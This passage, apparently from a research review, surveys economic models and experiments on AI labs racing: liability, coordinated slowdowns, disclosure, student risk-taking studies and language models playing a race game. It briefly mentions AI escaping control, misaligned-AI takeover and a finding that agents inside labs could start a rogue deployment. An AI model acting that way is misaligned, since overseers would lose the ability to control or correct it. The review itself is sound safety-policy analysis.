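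With weaker tests and mobile customers, waiting is always the better choice. A company that releases alone bears the cost of finding out whether this kind of AI is safe, and its rival learns the answer for free. Both therefore wait and earn 0.024 each, although they would have earned 0.055 each by releasing together.

Here, waiting too long means waiting longer than is best for the companies' profits. Customers also benefit from safe AI, and other people are harmed when AI fails, so what is best for the companies may not be best for society. In the example with weaker tests, the companies' reluctance to go first benefits society if the total harm from unsafe systems is more than about 1.2 times the total benefit of safe ones in one period.

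More similar systems make a race to the bottom more likely. If the two systems are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe, a company with a safe system will probably face a competitor later, which makes its head start more valuable. If the systems in the example with reliable tests were independent, a company would earn about 0.35 if both companies waited and 0.31 if it released alone, so it would wait if it expected its rival to wait. It would still release if it expected its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by the fear of missing out.

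These results leave out two things that matter for advanced AI. In the model, a company can end the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it after one period, which would not be true of a stolen model or an AI that had escaped control. The main version also has no price competition, although Choi and colleagues examine a variant in which competition lowers profits and benefits consumers.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

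Labs have at least two selfish reasons to move too fast. They want to beat their rivals, and they bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

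Gan takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, three labs racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research effort, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

If Gan first removes the contest for the prize, more than 90 percent of the difference in risk disappears. If he first makes each lab bear all the danger it causes, the contest accounts for less of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

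However, Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make labs put half of their computing power into capability research, rather than measuring how strongly labs want to win. His calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such speed, but other causes could produce the same speed. For a period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make labs put half of their computing power into capability research.

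In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as the danger from the whole industry at a given level of research stays the same. If every new lab adds a danger of its own, each lab may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and with most of *Racing to the Precipice*. The agreement adds only moderate support, because all three models assume that the prize goes mainly to the winner.

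Gan also finds that the contest would disappear if every lab published its discoveries at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. *Racing to the Precipice* finds harm in a different kind of openness, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but do not gain their abilities. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave out some research, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

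Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can do alone. They find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly promising to go slower, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's calculations, competitors slow down only partially, and most of the possible reduction in risk requires a rule that applies to every company.

### How well the assumptions hold

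The models depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. This trade-off is real for some safety work, such as testing before release, but doubtful for the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. A company that wants customers to rely on its AI has to prevent everyday failures, so stronger competition should increase this kind of safety work. The paper argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which does little to improve the product. If so, the models describe the risk of rare catastrophes better than the risk of everyday failures.

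Slower development is not always safer. In Gan's model, delay helps by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with the current systems. If all the danger came from using those systems and none from building stronger ones, slower development could increase the total risk.

The most important assumption is that the first company wins a large prize. In *Racing to the Precipice*, lower enmity between rivals reduces the danger, and in Choi and colleagues' model, a race to the bottom occurs only if the first-mover advantage is large enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The lead changed often in 2026, which supports the doubt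 about these benefits, at least for products on sale.

Companies could also make the prize smaller by agreeing to share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each company promises to donate a fraction of its enormous profits to good causes if it wins. The winner then keeps less and a loser gets some of what it wanted, so companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

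Bova and colleagues express this as a reduction in enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize, and companies see a donated prize as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 of its former level. For a company with a lead of 0.3 and an original enmity of e = 1, this raises the safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. In their main version, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives up its profits while others keep theirs. Bova and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company with that much wealth might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break its promise.

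Askell and colleagues discuss the remaining assumption, that customers do not pay for safety. In an ideal market, buyers with accurate information would avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that expected to stay in business would protect its reputation. The AI market falls short of this ideal because few customers can inspect a model. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor alternative when one failure might be irreversible.

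Even well-informed customers would not pay for every kind of safety. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault, which would endanger pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as an AI example, since the people it could harm are often not the ones buying it. Microsoft asked for facial recognition regulation that would require companies to reduce these risks.

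Liability can make a company count the harm to other people, and a moderate increase may be enough to make it delay release. In the example with reliable tests and loyal customers, both companies release early when liability is 1. Above about 1.06, a company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and above about 1.31 it would wait whatever its rival did.

Choi and colleagues set a company's ideal liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is what consumers gain from a safe system for every unit of the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company does, it should pay for half the harm, because a company that paid for all the harm but kept only half the benefit would be too cautious. This rule corrects the incentives of a single company, or of two that decide together, but two rivals may still race. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for release rules based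 on risk assessments.

Liability works less well for the harms that most worry people. A company may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages it could not pay. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one developer. And if one company suddenly moved far ahead of the rest, Askell and colleagues expect that neither customers nor courts could react in time. In that situation, they favour safety measures that apply before release.

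They also think that people in AI companies care about more than money, and that these other motives mostly favour caution. To examine the worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they warn that people who come to believe this may help to make it true. The models are also biased towards pessimism because they cover a single race, while companies that compete repeatedly can reward and punish one another.

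Askell and colleagues list five factors that make a company more likely to be careful when its rivals might not be: trust that the others will also be careful, a large gain if all are careful, a small loss from being the only careful one, a small gain from being careless while the others are careful, and a large loss if all are careless. Reputation, liability and regulation directly affect the last four, and trust tends to grow once rivals can see that carelessness no longer benefits them.

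How much a company needs to trust its rival depends on the other four factors. In Choi and colleagues' model with perfect tests, loyal customers and independent risks, a company should wait to release its system if it thinks there is at least a 22 percent chance that its rival will wait too. If both systems share the same flaws, the company does better by releasing early even when its rival is certain to wait.

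## Models of when rivals can slow down together

Most of the models described so far let each company decide once how careful to be. Real companies can watch one another and change course, so a company that would not slow down alone might do so if it expected its rivals to follow. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as favouring a slowdown if every competitor joined in. Anthropic's chief executive added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

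### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. If time is measured in years, a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per year. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

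The firms face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the level of safety. Once it goes above that level, both face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms are racing when both develop at full speed, and pacing when both advance at the rate g at which safety advances.

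Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard above the safety level is a constant, λ. A profit stream of 1 a year that grows at rate x and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − x). This gives the value of each shared future:

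- **Pacing:** profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- **Racing:** profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). So the danger that racing adds must be at least as large as the profit growth it adds.

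With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms would earn more by racing, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others.

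### Why a shared preference is not enough

The threshold compares two futures that the firms would have to choose together, but each firm controls only its own speed. With a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.15, joint pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and joint racing 6.7 times, so both firms prefer joint pacing. But if one firm raced while the other kept pacing forever, the racing firm's profits would grow at 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year. Its future would be worth 1/(0.15 + 0.10 − 0.20) = 20 times its current yearly profit, twice as much as under joint pacing.

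Pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the rival would respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat is enough when both firms can see each other's progress immediately. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away, so a firm that breaks away gets 6.7 instead of 10.

At a high enough hazard, no threat is needed. For a firm whose own capability sets the level of danger, racing adds (1 − g)α to profit growth, whatever speed its rival has chosen. In the example this is 0.15, and above that hazard the firm would rather pace for its own sake. The two thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions:

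| Hazard above the safety level | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same thresholds apply to a weighted average of the hazards the firms would face in a race.

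In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety. If the rival will join it in pacing once it catches up, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down brings only a short period of safety, and the leader loses its lead. By their calculation, racing is then worth slightly more to the leader (0.345) than slowing down (0.340), so a leader that distrusts its rival will keep racing.

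The model implies that a moderately dangerous technology can be harder to pace than a very dangerous one. Safety research has a second benefit in the model, because faster progress in safety reduces what firms give up by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.06.

Firms can also wait too long to slow down, because the hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up with what they have already built. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, two firms that are level would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years.

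### Seeing a rival's progress late

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not learn of a breakthrough until months after it happens. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival later starts to race.

Their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can survive. The figures below use the same example:

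| Hazard above the safety level | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside a lab before release. But they assume a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. Unreleased models may be dangerous too, since METR found that AI agents inside labs could plausibly start a rogue deployment.

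When there is a delay, both firms could also still race at any level of hazard, because neither can lower the danger by holding back if the other is going to race anyway.

In *Racing to Ruin*, slowing down means stopping development permanently. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they always stop eventually, but competition makes them stop late. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises as the technology advances. If the firms split the market evenly regardless of capability, they stop after one year, when the hazard has reached 0.3. If a more capable firm wins a larger share, they may continue for up to 3.5 years, until the hazard is 0.8.

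Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose each firm sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the other values are those in their illustration, including a very high hazard of 1 a year. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it takes 15 months on average, it is not, because each firm would rather continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than ten months on average, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would follow quickly.

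Slightly better monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if much better monitoring would help. This result depends on firms being unable to restart development after stopping. A lab that can restart loses less if it slows down and its rivals do not follow.

### How much time a common rule would buy

In Gan's model of three labs, a shared rule lengthens the period before AI surpasses human scientists from 18 months to 69. When 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 5.8 percent.

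A racing lab that arrives a month later loses 2.75 percent of the value of its future. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, and a lower chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership accounts for the other 2.5. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but each lab counts only its own third of that benefit, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A racing lab therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would lower the total hazard over the period by at least 8.25 percentage points (3 × 2.75).

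Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to a rival, and the labs count the whole benefit. An extra month is then worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by just 0.25 points, one thirty-third of the reduction needed without the rule.

Moderate cuts in research buy surprisingly little time. If the racing labs all cut capability research from 50 to 25 percent of their computing power, the period would last not 36 months but 22.1. Gan's formula for the number of months, T, is:

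2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/25) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 3.59

The square root is there because halving the computing power for research slows the research by only about 29 percent. That slowdown alone would stretch 18 months to 25.5. But the labs' total computing power doubles every six months, so slower labs do more of their research with larger computers, which brings the figure down to 22.1 months.

A rule that stretched the period to 69 months would have to limit capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which is close to a halt and much stricter than what most people mean by "pacing". If the rule could extend the period by at most a year, the best share for capability research would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

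These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe but also tries 25 percent, one forecasting group's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, the model cannot explain why labs would hold back at 50 percent, because they would go faster even without a contest.

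The length of the slowdown depends much more on how quickly safety researchers learn than on the racing labs' original timetable. When Gan varies that timetable from 9 to 36 months, the common rule gives between 63 and 84 months. If extra time taught the researchers nothing, even labs acting together would not slow down.

Gan also leaves out the labs' income from customers during the period, so under a common rule they lose little by waiting, apart from discounting at 3 percent a year. Labs with large bills to pay might choose a much shorter delay. But the rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff, and a government that counted the harm to everyone else might want a longer delay.

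### One lab's restraint

A careful lab might hope to slow the whole industry by setting an example. Gan calculates how far this would work:

| Research share of the careful lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Most of this reduction comes from the lab no longer adding to the danger itself. If its rivals had continued as before, the risk would have fallen from 75 percent to about 61 percent, and their partial slowdown lowers it further to 57 percent.

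If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up rather than slow down too. This happens when the prize for leadership is small compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times what each lab keeps. Gan's main example is exactly at that threshold, so small changes in his assumptions could reverse how rivals respond to a slight slowdown.

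Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down on condition that others follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and one firm's slowdown may lead to lasting restraint by both. Gan's figures are a fair guide to what a lab achieves by slowing down if its rivals ignore its example or adjust only to their new chances of winning, but they probably understate the effect of a conditional offer that rivals believe and can check.

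Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In his model, the accord could make the race safer but does not slow it, because each lab gains as much as before from moving faster. If every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Racing labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

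The model takes the amount of safety work as given, so it cannot show whether the accord's audits would increase that work. It also leaves out how audits could help labs check on one another, the effect that matters most to Fudenberg and Koh. Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, which limits that benefit.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

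The models seem to disagree about whether openness helps rivals slow down. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, and Gan finds that labs would stop racing if they shared every discovery immediately.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much luck the models include. Armstrong and colleagues' model has none, so the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-country version. A country's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate set by a number m. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes decisive.

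Knowledge of a rival's strength then has two opposing effects. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut their safety work. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is lower. Armstrong and colleagues' own model also has an exception, since public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with skipping precautions.

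Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of ignorance about a rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model is right, but it shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race.

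The rest of the disagreement comes from what rivals learn and what they can do about it:

| Model | What rivals learn | What they can do next | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Set their safety level once | Usually more danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable each country is, with luck also affecting who wins | Set their safety level once | More danger only if small leads are decisive |
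| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How far the other firm has advanced | Change speed at any time | Restraint becomes easier |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other firm has stopped | Stop for good, or wait | Usually less danger, but sometimes more when trust is low |
| Gan | Every discovery the others make | Use it at once | The race disappears |

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a team cannot punish a rival for cutting corners, because everyone chooses only once. A team can use information to judge how tempting it is to cut corners, but not to enforce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other, so a firm has less to gain by breaking away if it expects its rivals to notice. However, the firms know where they stand from the start, so the model leaves out the shock of discovering that a rival is close behind.

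Gan's result concerns discoveries that rivals can use to catch up. Sharing these discoveries ends the contest and makes each lab's research advance all the labs equally, so a lab that works faster also has to take into account all the danger it adds.

Labs trying to slow down together most need to know whether each is keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator could confirm this without publishing a lab's exact capabilities, which would avoid some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Public rankings already cover released models, but unreleased models are harder because the evaluator's report might reveal that a lab had fallen behind or that a rival was about to overtake it.

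## Laboratory experiments on racing

The models assume that companies work out their best choice and then make it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by paying people to play a simplified race. In the experiment closest to the AI models, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to act as companies competing to develop a technology (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

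### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

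Unsafe choices also earned players 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. However, they increased the risk of a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who chose it in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk.

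The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their approach:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, a player does better by matching the rival. But players could also choose Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, a player who did this against an always-Safe rival would win with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and would expect about 99 points instead of 59. As in the AI race models, a player gains by being slightly less careful than a careful rival.

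### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on people's general attitude to risk, which they measured by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles.

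The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate was significantly higher than in the other groups. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference, apparently by mistake.) But the new group took part later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and accounted for the pairing of players.

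### What predicted unsafe choices

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. Exploratory findings like these need to be replicated with new participants, because researchers who check many patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of doing so were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, gave a coefficient of only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

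Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this effect was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis (coefficient 0.217).

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After both players chose Safe in a round, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, position had no clear effect.

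Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but players who were behind also had a financial reason to choose Unsafe. In the game, losers never suffered a setback, so anyone who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. A lab that expects to lose an AI race has no such protection if the winner causes a catastrophe.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate competition

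Every participant had a rival, and competition was equally strong in all three groups, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a competitor. Many might have done so anyway, because Unsafe paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that even the link between a participant's choice and the rival's previous move is only an association, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

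The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas in the AI race models much of the danger falls on other people. The experiment cannot show whether participants would have been more careful if their choices could have hurt someone else.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which members of a population copy strategies that earn more. Earlier work on this kind of race, such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), included only developers that always or never take precautions. The new model adds two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

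When earnings strongly influence which strategies people copy, the model predicts very many unsafe choices at lower levels of maximum risk and almost none at 90 percent. Real participants showed no such drop. The model fits their choices best when earnings have little influence and people often switch strategies at random, so the fit is weak evidence that the model explains their behaviour.

### Experiments that varied the competition

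Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested more directly whether competition makes people take risks. In each of 15 rounds, they gave 192 Norwegian students 100 tokens each to keep or bet on a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. In each group, the student with the most tokens won a cash prize and the others got nothing. The best strategy was always to bet nothing, because anyone who kept all 100 tokens would beat every rival who bet and lost.

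| Contest | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two contestants | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four contestants | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four contestants, told the winner's total after each round | 50.5 | 20% |

Since Eriksen and Kvaløy set the number of contestants, this is better evidence that competition itself increases risk-taking. But they also doubled the prize in the four-person contests, from 50 to 100 Norwegian kroner, to keep average earnings the same.

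Hearing the winner's total encouraged the other students to take more risks, even though the rules had not changed. The higher the total in one round, the more they bet in the next. They heard about the winning bets but not about the more common losing ones. Public rankings of AI models are similarly one-sided, since they show labs a rival's successful model but not the risks behind it.

In the AI race models, carelessness is a sensible response to a bad situation. But these students took risks that made them less likely to win. If executives make the same mistake, changing their incentives may not be enough to make them careful.

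Other experiments have had more mixed results. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests and varied how much a small advantage in performance mattered for winning. Players were especially likely to take more risk when they had many rivals and small advantages mattered a lot.

By contrast, Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, varied how competitive the setting was while keeping the money at stake equivalent. People were slightly more cautious after more competition, but the difference was not significant. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) found signs that some people enjoy risk for its own sake and that paying them by contest might weaken this inclination. Competition can increase risk-taking, but the effect depends on how the contest is designed.

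### Leaders and followers in patent races

In patent race experiments, players pay to speed up their research. They don't make choices about safety, but the results show how competition affects speed.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, paired students in Zurich and paid the leader of each pair 200 points a round. When the two were level, they either split the 200 points or, under full competition, earned nothing. Full competition made level players invest about 35 percent more when the race was likely to be long and 28 percent more when it was likely to be short. It made players who were behind invest less, because catching up no longer brought them a share of the profit.

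Aghion and colleagues also describe a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds that varied the number of contestants. When there were more contestants, each invested less, but the group invested more in total.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied the players' starting positions. Players tried hardest when they were level, and leaders tried harder than followers. Zizzo's earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), did not vary the strength of competition and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind.

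Followers in patent races often slow down, whereas some of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants took more risks when they were behind. Much of the difference may arise because a patent-race follower saves money by giving up, while a trailing player in the AI race game gains by choosing Unsafe. A lab that is behind could slow down or take more risks, depending on whether it cuts research spending or safety work.

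The evidence that close rivals race hardest is more consistent, and it supports the concern that the small gaps between labs in late 2026 push them to move faster. Closeness may also make cooperation easier at first. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Pairs who started level were more likely to cooperate than unequal pairs, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

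### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the two-player game, each against itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared the models with the human participants and grouped everyone's play into four styles. The most common were a cautious start and an aggressive start.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious start | Aggressive start | Other styles |
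|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Three small Gemini models | 73–83% | 0–2% | 77–83% | 17–23% |

People's play varied much more than that of most models. The models also differed from one another in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, while GPT-5-nano was cautious at all three levels. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the rival's previous move, which best predicted people's choices, was little help in predicting the model's.

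A model's instructions had a much larger effect than people's own attitudes to risk. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The researchers tested only two models in races of three to five companies, and neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies increased. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the researchers could not separate the effect of more rivals from the effects of those changes.

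It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent.

Pham and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how AI would advise a real lab or make decisions for it. They warn against treating a model's choices in the game as a measure of its general safety or its fitness to act on its own. They advise researchers who simulate races with AI models to check that the models can follow the game, and to report how the models respond to rivals as well as how often they choose Unsafe.

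### From volunteers to boards

Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played against an anonymous stranger for a £2 prize, in sessions of about 20 minutes. They had no customers, regulators or reputation to consider. A company's board can take advice, discuss a decision for weeks and be held responsible for it later, all of which may make it more careful. But people who choose to run a company in an intense race may be more competitive than the average student, and they have far more to gain.

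The experiments are most useful for showing that a contest can change how ordinary people behave. Eriksen and Kvaløy's students did not need to be unusually reckless to bet more when they had more rivals, so executives might plausibly respond in a similar way. The size of the effect in a laboratory is weak evidence of its size in a company, and data from real organisations are a better guide.

Experience might protect executives from some of the students' mistakes, but it only partly helped the students. In the most competitive contests, the share of students who bet nothing rose from less than 10 percent in the first rounds to just over 30 percent in the last. Those who kept betting tended to bet more as the game went on. Boards are unlikely to get 15 quick rounds of practice, and they may wait much longer to see the results of their decisions.

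## Evidence from other fields where competition and coordination can be compared

Researchers can rarely assign companies or hospitals to more or less competition at random, but they can sometimes use natural experiments. In these, a new law, an accident of geography or some other outside cause puts comparable organisations in different conditions, and researchers compare what happens to them. The comparison is less reliable when the groups also differ in other ways. A sudden change in English hospital policy comes close to a randomised trial, while a link between airlines' profits and their accidents is much weaker evidence about competition.

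### Races to solve protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the molecule that fits the data. The results go into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with dates and objective quality scores. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the biologists had set aside, and how much of the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles.

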